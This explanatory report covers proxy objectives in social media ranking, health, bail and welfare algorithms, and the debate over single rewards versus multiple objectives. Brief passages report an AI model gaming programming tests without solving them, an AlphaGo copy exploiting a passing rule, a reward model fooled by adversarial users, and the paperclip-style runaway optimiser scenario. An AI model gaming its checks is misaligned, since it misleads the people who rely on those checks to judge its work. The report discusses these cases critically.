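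Stated preferences do not always favour people's own group. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts by others of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preferences reduced this effect. People may be embarrassed about favouring their own race but content to favour their own party. If so, ranking by stated preferences would correct only the racial bias.

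In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feeds should promote. The resulting order of posts had no correlation with the engagement order, so engagement ranking was a poor guide to what they had asked for. But Epstein told 404 Media that feeds based on people's values might become "value echo chambers", although he also suspected that many people value seeing a variety of views.

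People may also want something in principle without enjoying it much in practice. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with others based on what they ideally wanted. With the first kind, people were more likely to choose what the system recommended and enjoyed it more, but with the second, they felt they had spent their time better and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that looked only at clicks would pick the first system and might lose customers.

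*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality information but engaged with low-quality posts. The researchers asked them to design a feed for an imaginary user, partly to reduce the pressure to make themselves look good. The participants put accuracy and diversity first but kept room for entertainment and posts relevant to that user. The researchers had excluded four people who showed no gap between stated and revealed preferences, so the interviews help to explain the gap but can't show how common it is.

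Users also seldom answer surveys, whereas they produce engagement data all the time. A platform that wants to rank by stated preferences has to train a model to predict most of the answers, and the model will make errors of its own. Engagement still dominates rankings, but Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already include predicted survey answers and that doing so can improve user retention.

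### Does the ranking change attitudes or well-being?

Much of the research here concerns affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other 25 has a gap of 50.

In the best-known experiments, run during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Those users saw substantially different political content and engaged less, but the change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that limited reshares, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political adverts also left attitudes unchanged.

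Gauthier and colleagues argue that removing an algorithm may not undo what it has already done. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the results in standard deviations:

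| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

People who switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They were also more likely to start following conservative activists. Users who had always had the algorithm kept following the accounts they had found through it after it was switched off, so it still influenced their chronological feeds. This could explain why switching off the algorithm had no effect on attitudes, either in this study or at Meta.

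The explanation is plausible, but people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The experiment also does not show that ranking for engagement makes people more conservative, because X's ranking promoted conservative posts at the time, and another platform, or X under another owner, might promote different ones.

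Changing only one kind of post in a feed makes it easier to identify cause. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension for ten days to move posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in users' X feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on the feeling thermometer. The amount of hostile content therefore seems to affect polarisation, even though switching between X's standard feeds did not detectably change it.

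The evidence on well-being is weaker. Readers in Milli's study felt both angrier and happier after seeing tweets from the engagement feed, but these were reactions to single tweets. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on life satisfaction after seven weeks. Neither result rules out harm to a small group of vulnerable users, because an average could easily hide it.

### Testing five other rankings

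*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the standard feed rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, three of which came from a competition among researchers. The experiment covered 9,386 people and ran for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension changed participants' feeds, while a control group kept the standard ranking.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
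|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of either party | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
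| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Diverse Approval used a language model to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, then ranked posts by the lower estimate. This can favour different posts than ranking by the average would. A post that Republicans would rate 5 and Democrats 1 has the same average as one that both would rate 3, but under this formula the first scores 1 and the second scores 3, so a post cannot rank highly by pleasing only one side.

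Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap on the feeling thermometer by 1.5 points. Affective polarisation in the United States has been rising by about 0.6 points a year, so the change equals about two and a half years of that rise. Participants felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own. The experiment was too small to show whether any ranking worked better than the others.

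On average, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Diverse Approval was the exception on X, where it reduced time spent. We would expect a small loss if a platform had already tuned its feed to maximise time spent. The gain on X suggests that its ranking wasn't the best one for keeping people there, so X could reduce polarisation and increase use together. X resembles the site in the four-attribute model that started with most of its resources unused. The team says in Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it does not know why the platforms differed.

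However, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The average effect was only 0.038 standard deviations, but it was larger for Challenging Stereotypes (0.064) and largest for Add News (0.068), which also had the largest estimated effect on polarisation. News can be depressing, and these rankings may have pushed out posts that people valued. Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change significantly.

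The effect on polarisation is small enough to treat with some caution. Stray and colleagues specified ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although dropout was similar across the groups. The result is more credible because it agrees with Piccardi's. The real effect could be larger, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones.

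The new rankings also relied on proxies. For example, the team planned to reward nuance but dropped that measure after finding that it mostly detected long comments. Some team members are now building open-source recommenders that users of the social network Bluesky will be able to choose. They hope a platform-wide change would have a larger effect, because journalists and politicians would write more constructively if that brought them readers. Such a change would also give publishers a reason to learn exactly what the software counts as constructive. They had no such reason during the experiment, which affected only a few thousand people's feeds.

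## What goes wrong when decision systems predict a substitute for the goal?

People can scroll past a badly ranked post in a feed, but they have much less choice when a hospital, court or welfare office uses a score to decide what happens to them. Developers train these systems to predict a target variable, which has to be an outcome that somebody has recorded. Insurers know what a patient cost last year but not how much care the patient needed. Police record arrests, which are not the same as crimes. A system can therefore predict its target very accurately and still make bad decisions.

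### A health programme that chose patients by cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that American health systems use to select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

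The researchers obtained records from a large academic hospital for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The bias arose as follows:

1. The software read a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race.
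2. It predicted the patient's total medical costs for the next year, and the hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need.
3. The predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995.
4. Black patients cost less than white patients who were equally ill. With the same number of chronic illnesses, the gap was $1,801 a year.
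5. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent.

A small example shows why accuracy didn't help. Dora and Ellen have the same three chronic illnesses. Dora lives near a hospital and sees specialists regularly, so her care costs $3,000 per illness, or $9,000 a year. Ellen can't easily get time off work and misses appointments, so hers costs $1,800 per illness, or $5,400 a year. If the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, perfect predictions lead it to admit Dora and reject Ellen. Ellen would need five illnesses to match Dora's predicted cost. A cruder model might predict $7,200 for each woman, and the programme would at least treat them alike by rejecting both.

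Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, work, child care, discrimination and distrust of doctors as possible reasons. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor. Less was spent on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

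To estimate the effect on admissions, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. (These are shares of the selected group. They are easy to misread as the proportion of Black patients who get help.)

### What a different target would change

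The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients and in the same way, each to predict a different target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
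| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to predict, but only by a few percentage points, so a developer comparing them on accuracy would have found all three reasonable. But the Black share of the selected group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

Cost was a defensible choice because the programme existed partly to save money, sick people tend to cost more, and a Society of Actuaries review of the ten most widely used algorithms judged them all by how well they predicted costs. Family doctors had a say in who joined, but their review did not correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have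 produced 29.2 per cent.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They tested this on past records, and in 2019 they still only hoped to include such changes in a future version.

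It is harder to tell what patients gained afterwards. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies the product as Optum's ImpactPro and lists its target as healthcare costs, but it relies on the 2019 study and so is no evidence about later versions. The case's influence on research is clearer. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* uses it to argue that conventional validation would have approved the model, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. The failure shows up only when someone asks whether cost is an acceptable substitute for need among people with unequal access to care.

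A hospital can check its predictions against blood tests and diagnoses, but in criminal justice nobody can observe all the offences people commit. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* therefore has to simulate those offences when it compares models trained on future arrests.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant will return to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 758,027 defendants in New York City to test whether a model could predict this better than judges.

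The data show whether a defendant returned to court only if a judge released them. Past decisions therefore determine which outcomes are on record, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose that, of 100 young defendants, 20 have gang tattoos, which judges can see but the data do not include. If released, 60 per cent of the tattooed defendants would miss court, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Judges jail all 20 and release the other 80, so a model trained on these records predicts that 10 per cent of young defendants will miss court. If a court followed the model and released all 100, the rate would be 20 per cent.

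Kleinberg and colleagues worked around this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because cases reach them more or less by chance, depending on who is working that day. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants. The next fifth jailed another 6.6 out of every 100, and missed court dates fell by 9.9 per cent. The researchers then took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and calculated the effect of jailing them in order of predicted risk, highest first. Jailing only 2.8 more out of every 100 would have achieved the same reduction.

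This comparison never releases anyone whom a judge had jailed, so it avoids the guesses about missing outcomes that are needed to evaluate a policy of ranking every defendant by risk. To evaluate that policy, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. They found that the model could reduce missed court dates by 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jail about 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. They also tried the harshest possible assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges had jailed would have missed court. The model would still achieve more than half of the first gain and a little under half of the second.

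### Aims that the prediction leaves out

A judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing aims that the model ignores. Kleinberg and colleagues call the error that results from ignoring those aims omitted payoff bias. For instance, a judge might release someone likely to miss court but jail someone who seems violent. A model that predicts only court attendance would make that judge look incompetent.

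The researchers checked the most obvious goals that the model left out. With the same number of people in jail, ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also reduced re-arrests by 11.1 per cent and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 per cent. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9 per cent of the people judges jailed and 90.1 per cent of those the model would have jailed. When the researchers stopped the model from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it lost almost none of its advantage. In this case the omitted outcomes mostly improved, because people likely to miss court were also more likely to commit other offences.

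The judges were not very skilled at weighing the whole person, which is the best reply to the complaint that a narrow prediction can't do justice to a complicated decision. They released almost half of the defendants in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released missed court. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it made better decisions than they did. When judges departed from their usual practice, they seem to have been reacting mostly to things that didn't matter.

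Dressel and Farid found that ordinary people predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues later got nearly the same result under similar conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), but algorithms did better than people in three other datasets. The algorithms' advantage was greatest when people received no immediate feedback on their predictions, which is probably closer to how judges work.

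The bail results come from simulations that assume judges follow every recommendation, whereas people often override algorithms, as *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) notes. The data also omitted jobs and families. Jail does more harm to a single parent who would lose her job than to someone with no dependants, but a ranking by risk treats them alike. Kleinberg and colleagues offer indirect evidence that judges were not already allowing for such things. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, judges who received guidelines based on predicted risk moved their decisions closer to those guidelines, though they may simply have deferred to official advice.

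Kleinberg and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to sentencing. A sentence depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of reoffending, and nobody measures most of these. Sentences based on a model's predictions could therefore be worse than those judges give now, even if the model predicted reoffending better than any judge.

### The case against predictive optimisation

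Wang and colleagues use "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict an individual's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such systems and studied eight of them closely. The gap between the aim and the target was often wide:

| System | What the decision is about | What the model predicts |
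|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (courts) | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or missing court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or several referrals within two years |
| Upstart (loans) | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Velogica (life insurance) | Insurance risk | Death, or the customer letting the policy lapse |

In the Allegheny example, officials help to decide which children go into foster care, so the model partly predicts what officials will do.

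This mismatch is one of seven objections. Another is that a correct prediction may not indicate what to do. For example, one patient may have a 90 per cent chance of an emergency admission, which extra care would reduce to 85 per cent, while a second has a 50 per cent chance, which the same care would reduce to 20 per cent. A ranking by risk gives the extra care to the first patient, although the second would benefit six times as much. Decisions can also change the outcome, as when high bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), who include Wang and all three of her co-authors, likewise observe that many automated decision systems are designed to solve prediction problems. But officials usually need to find out what would help.

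Two of the objections concern accuracy. The first is that training data may not match the place where an office uses the model. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions before trial, was trained on 1.5 million cases from across the United States, but in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. Its thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people. The second objection is that individual futures are hard to predict with any method. Epic sold hospitals a tool that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to one who does not, so guessing gets 0.5.

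The remaining three concern the people being judged. A system may work less well for some groups, and a statistical correction may leave the underlying inequality in place. People need a way to challenge errors, but a proper appeals process uses much of the staff time the system was supposed to save. People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. A proposed formula for allocating kidneys favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Because younger patients would rank higher, people with kidney disease would have had a reason not to protect their kidneys.

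Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "illegitimate by default" unless the developer can explain how they avoid these flaws. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they place the emphasis differently, arguing that these flaws cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms". Developers advertise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so this argument is harder for them to dismiss as a matter of values.

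Most of the objections also apply to people. Judges rely on experience from other places, predict poorly and treat groups differently, and the bail study suggests that they can do worse than a model. But that finding doesn't resolve the objection about interventions. If defendants miss court because they forget the date or can't get a lift, a reminder or a bus ticket might do more good than better decisions about whom to jail. A sensible test would compare a proposed system with the best available alternative, even if that alternative predicts nothing about individuals.

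### How a threshold hides doubt

Suppose an office investigates everyone with a predicted probability of fraud above 0.5. If the scores are calibrated, 49 out of 100 people who score 0.51 are innocent, compared with one out of 100 who score 0.99. The office treats them all the same, and may record only the words "high risk". Someone who scores 0.49 is not investigated, despite being hardly different from someone who scores 0.51.

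Keeping the score would help, but the score is itself uncertain. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions for everybody. One estimates a person's risk at 9.3 per cent and the other at 40.0 per cent, but both scores fall below the 50 per cent threshold, so the predictions don't show the difference. A bank that sets interest rates by risk would charge this person very different amounts depending on which model it happened to use.

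Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models perform almost equally well but make different predictions for the same individuals. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found that such models can disagree strongly on real datasets, and recommended that developers report the amount of disagreement as they do error rates.

Two equally accurate models can disagree about which patients need treatment. If each model classifies the same 1,000 patients and is right about 900, each makes 100 mistakes. If 60 of those mistakes are on the same patients, each model also makes 40 that the other avoids, so they disagree about 80 patients. With no shared mistakes, they would disagree about 200. The hospital has no reason to prefer either model, but its choice determines whether the patients on whom the models disagree are treated.

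More accurate models have less room to disagree. If each model were right about 980 of 1,000 patients, they could differ on at most 40. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that, in several medical tasks, models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave conflicting predictions for the same patients. Models with greater capacity conflicted less because they were more accurate. The disagreement was concentrated in some patients, so a hospital could run several models and send the disputed cases to a doctor. In the first example, the doctor would see the 80 disputed patients, but not the 60 whom both models got wrong.

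In *Cloud Ethics* (2020), the political geographer Louise Amoore makes a similar philosophical argument that an algorithm's single output conceals the alternatives behind it. An official who reads "high risk" does not see the other settings and thresholds that might have produced a different answer, so the result looks more inevitable than it was. Predictive multiplicity makes part of this claim measurable. A human decision also ends in a single verdict, but a judge can give reasons that a higher court can examine. An official who saw "between 9 and 40 per cent" instead of one number would at least know that the answer depended on somebody's choice.

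### A welfare model that was meant to be fair

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Dutch authorities using an algorithm had already wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, which caused a scandal. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing a system called Smart Check in 2019. It would replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong, and the city hoped to investigate fewer applications while finding more of the real errors.

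Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and its model was of a type whose workings people can inspect. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They consulted outside experts and a council that included welfare recipients. The council's criticism led them to drop some variables, but the council still opposed the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

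The designers also had to choose a definition of fairness, and decided that honest applicants from different groups should face the same risk of a wrongful investigation. This aim is reasonable but can conflict with others. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with serious errors in 200 applications from the first group and 100 from the second. A system flags half of the faulty applications and 5 per cent of the correct ones in each group. Honest applicants then face equal risks, but 29 per cent of the flags in the first group are wrong, compared with 47 per cent in the second.

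In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Removing nationality from the inputs had not removed its influence, just as leaving out race had not made the health software neutral. The training data were one possible cause. The model had learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it was trained to predict what investigators had found among the people they had chosen to investigate. These were also selective labels, and any prejudice in those choices could have affected them.

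The city responded by reweighting the training data so that faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities counted for less and those from people with Western nationalities counted for more. Afterwards, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But when the city tried the model on live applications, some biases remained, including one against women, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city abandoned Smart Check, and the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists September 2023 as its end date.

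Unusually, the city had also tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Dropping the model therefore did not give Amsterdam a fair system, because the caseworkers it was supposed to replace were also biased. The city might never have measured their bias without the project.

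## Is one number ever enough, and do more numbers help?

Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own, and New York's judges predicted worse than a model trained to imitate them. Psychologists had long known of similar results. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) described 111 students admitted to the University of Oregon's graduate program in psychology. Some years later, their teachers rated them from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes compared these ratings with the admissions committee's original opinions and with two simple formulas that each added up a student's test score, undergraduate grades and a measure of how selective their college was.

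| Prediction | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee | 0.19 |
| Formula with weights fitted to half of the students | 0.38 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.48 |

The committee's figure covers only 23 students. It probably also understates the committee's accuracy, because the applicants the committee rated lowest never became students. But Dawes searched the literature and found no study in which experts beat a statistical formula when both used the same information.

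An equal-weights formula is easy to work out by hand. One of Dawes's applicants has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants score between 500 and 800 on the test and have grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0. The first applicant is 83 per cent of the way up the test range and 30 per cent of the way up the grade range, for a total of 113. The second is at 60 and 70 per cent, for a total of 130, and ranks higher.

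Dawes argues that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did. Weighting every variable equally often works well because fitted weights are unreliable in small samples. Dawes estimates that reliable fitting requires at least 15 to 20 cases for each variable.

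This is a good argument for using one number to combine information. But people still have to choose the variables, and each variable has to be related to the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others. It is also little evidence about what happens under optimisation pressure, since nobody was searching through millions of possible students for the one with the highest total.

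### When one score is justified

Games provide the best evidence that one number can withstand heavy optimisation. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing, received a reward of 0 until the end of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, and found them very difficult to combine. AlphaZero learned them all together because they all help to win. Formal mathematical proofs are similar, since a program can check every step.

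Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, give four conditions for using a single score. The objectives must be measurable, commensurable (comparable on a common scale), stable across contexts, and legitimately tradeable. A courier firm's goals of saving fuel and saving drivers' time meet all four. The firm can measure both and convert them to money, the prices are much the same on every route, and burning a little more fuel to save ten minutes wrongs nobody. If the firm adds the safety of children near a school, the last two conditions fail, because safety matters more at the end of the school day than at midnight and the firm has no right to trade it for speed.

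Zhou and colleagues also propose a test of whether a metric is an acceptable substitute for human judgement. It passes if it ranks actions in nearly the same order as people do, if choosing the top-scoring action rarely breaks a rule, and if neither result gets much worse under difficult conditions. Suppose a hospital requires a rank correlation of at least 0.9 and violations in at most 1 per cent of cases. Under difficult conditions, it allows the correlation to fall by 0.05 and violations to rise by one percentage point. A chatbot's reward model has a correlation of 0.93 and a violation rate of 0.5 per cent in ordinary use, but 0.90 and 4 per cent when users try to trick it. The model fails because violations rose by 3.5 percentage points, more than the one point allowed.

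The test is useful but requires a sample of the human judgements that the metric was supposed to replace. It also shows why an automatic check is not always enough. Programming tests are clear and quick, yet GPT-5.6 Sol often found ways to pass METR's without solving the problem. Even Go needs careful rules, and Thomas and Uminsky mention a copy of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, that learned to pass forever when its programmers allowed passing.

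### Weighted sums, Pareto fronts and floors

If one measure is not enough, the usual next step is scalarisation, which combines several objectives into one number, most simply through a weighted sum. Suppose a doctor can choose among three treatments, each scored out of 10 for relief and safety. Treatment A scores (10, 0), B scores (0, 10) and C scores (4, 4).

| Weight on relief | Weight on safety | A | B | C |
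|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

C is the only treatment that is both fairly effective and fairly safe, but no weighting selects it. If the weight on relief is w, A scores 10w and B scores 10(1 − w), so one of them always scores at least 5.

All three treatments are on the Pareto front. An option is on the front if no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A treatment scoring (3, 3) would not be on it, because C is better on both objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a weighted sum can never select an option from a part of the front that curves inwards. C is in such a part. If it scored (6, 6), the front would bulge outwards there, and C would win for any weight on relief between 0.4 and 0.6.

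A weighted sum rejects C because tossing a coin between A and B gives an average of 5 for relief and 5 for safety, which is better than C on both. Comparing averages may suit a courier firm choosing among thousands of routes, but a patient would get either a dangerous treatment or a useless one.

A constraint avoids the problem. If the doctor requires at least 3 on each objective, only C qualifies. In the recommender example with four attributes, a minimum of 4 on diversity and well-being would have given the site a utility of 19.7 instead of 14.1, close to the best possible 20. However, the designers would have had to measure both attributes.

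Floors have problems too. Someone has to choose the floor, just as someone has to choose the weights. A floor of 5 would rule out all three treatments, and a floor of 3 would reject a treatment scoring (10, 2.9) but accept one scoring (3, 3).

A single number can also select C, as long as it isn't a weighted sum. Multiplying the two scores gives 0, 0 and 16, and taking the lower score gives 0, 0 and 4. One of the alternative feed rankings used the lower score, so that a post could not succeed by pleasing only one party. A priority order, in which safety always comes first and relief only breaks ties, is harder to reproduce with one number. If safety comes in whole points and relief never exceeds 10, 100 × safety + relief works, but if safety can differ by any amount, however small, no single number can represent the order.

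### Is reward enough?

Silver and colleagues generalise from AlphaZero to suggest that maximising a reward in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about the location. They also suggest that the choice of reward may hardly matter. A machine that earns a point for every round pebble it collects might learn to navigate to beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually set up a pebble-collecting company.

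Vamplew and colleagues reply that the pebble collector closely resembles a well-known warning about AI, in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Both sides could be right. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about where abilities come from, and a machine could acquire all of those abilities while pursuing something nobody wants. Even if the hypothesis is true, it gives no reason to think that a simple reward is safe, and Vamplew and colleagues criticise Silver and colleagues for not discussing safety at all.

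The other objections concern what a machine loses when its objectives are combined into a single reward. Suppose a taxi firm combines speed and energy use in one reward, then gives energy more weight because the price of electricity has doubled. A system that has learned about speed and energy separately can apply the new weights almost at once, while one that has seen only the total has to learn again. Separate objectives also make it easier to explain a bad decision and to notice a trade-off that nobody prepared for. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system can tell that the trade-off is new, it can call a person or shut down.

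Vamplew and colleagues' argument from biology is weaker. Animals have separate drives for food, water and avoiding pain, and they value food more when they are hungry. But Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution produced these drives by selecting for one thing, reproductive success. Silver and colleagues could reply that the drives are just a good way of maximising it.

A related question has a mathematical answer. Richard Sutton, one of the authors of *Reward is enough*, had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove that this holds, on their reading of it, if and only if a person's preferences meet five conditions:

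1. Completeness: the person can compare any two prospects, even if only to say that they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: if the person prefers A to B, mixing each with the same chance of C does not change that.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two possible futures may shrink the difference between them by a fixed factor, but cannot reverse it.

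Ordinary goals can break these conditions. Wanting a different bedtime story each night breaks the fifth, because which story is better tonight depends on last night's. Designers can often fix this by letting the reward depend on a record of earlier nights. Refusing to accept any chance of a privacy violation, whatever the benefit, breaks the fourth.

Constraints can break the third. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest average fare, provided that its average safety margin is at least 0. A careful route earns 4 with a margin of 0, and a reckless one earns 10 with a margin of −2, so the firm prefers the careful route. A third route earns 4 and is very safe, with a margin of 2. Now suppose the firm flips a coin to choose between this safe route and one of the other two. If the other route is the careful one, the average fare is 4 and the average margin is 1. If it is the reckless one, the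 averages are 7 and 0, which the constraint allows, so the firm now prefers the reckless route, and no single reward can reproduce that switch.

This may be as much a criticism of the constraint as of the reward. A limit on average safety lets the firm offset dangerous journeys with safe ones, which its passengers probably wouldn't want. Bowling and colleagues say their result shows exactly what the hypothesis requires, without confirming or refuting it. They also give an efficient algorithm for working out the reward from preferences that meet the five conditions. But designers would first need to know those preferences, including what people would want in situations nobody has thought about yet.

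### Deciding first which objectives apply

Zhou and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant needs to work out which objectives apply before it optimises anything. Their rule has four main steps:

1. From the situation, identify the relevant objectives, the constraints, the people affected, and what remains uncertain.
2. Discard every action that would break a constraint.
3. Among the remaining actions, choose the best by softer preferences such as helpfulness and style.
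4. If no action remains, or if it is unclear which constraints apply, ask a question, refuse, or refer the case to a person.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a medical letter. Writing the summary scores 9 for usefulness and 5 for the amount of personal detail it reveals, while declining scores 1 and 0. The assistant should write the summary if the letter is the user's own, but decline if it belongs to a colleague who has not agreed. The scores are the same in both cases, so any fixed weighting of them selects the same response, which is wrong in one of the cases.

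Zhou et al. state this as a formal proposition about scores that ignore context. They accept that it does not rule out a single score, because a designer could add the colleague's consent as another input. The harder task is deciding which facts the system must take into account, and better weights do not help with that.

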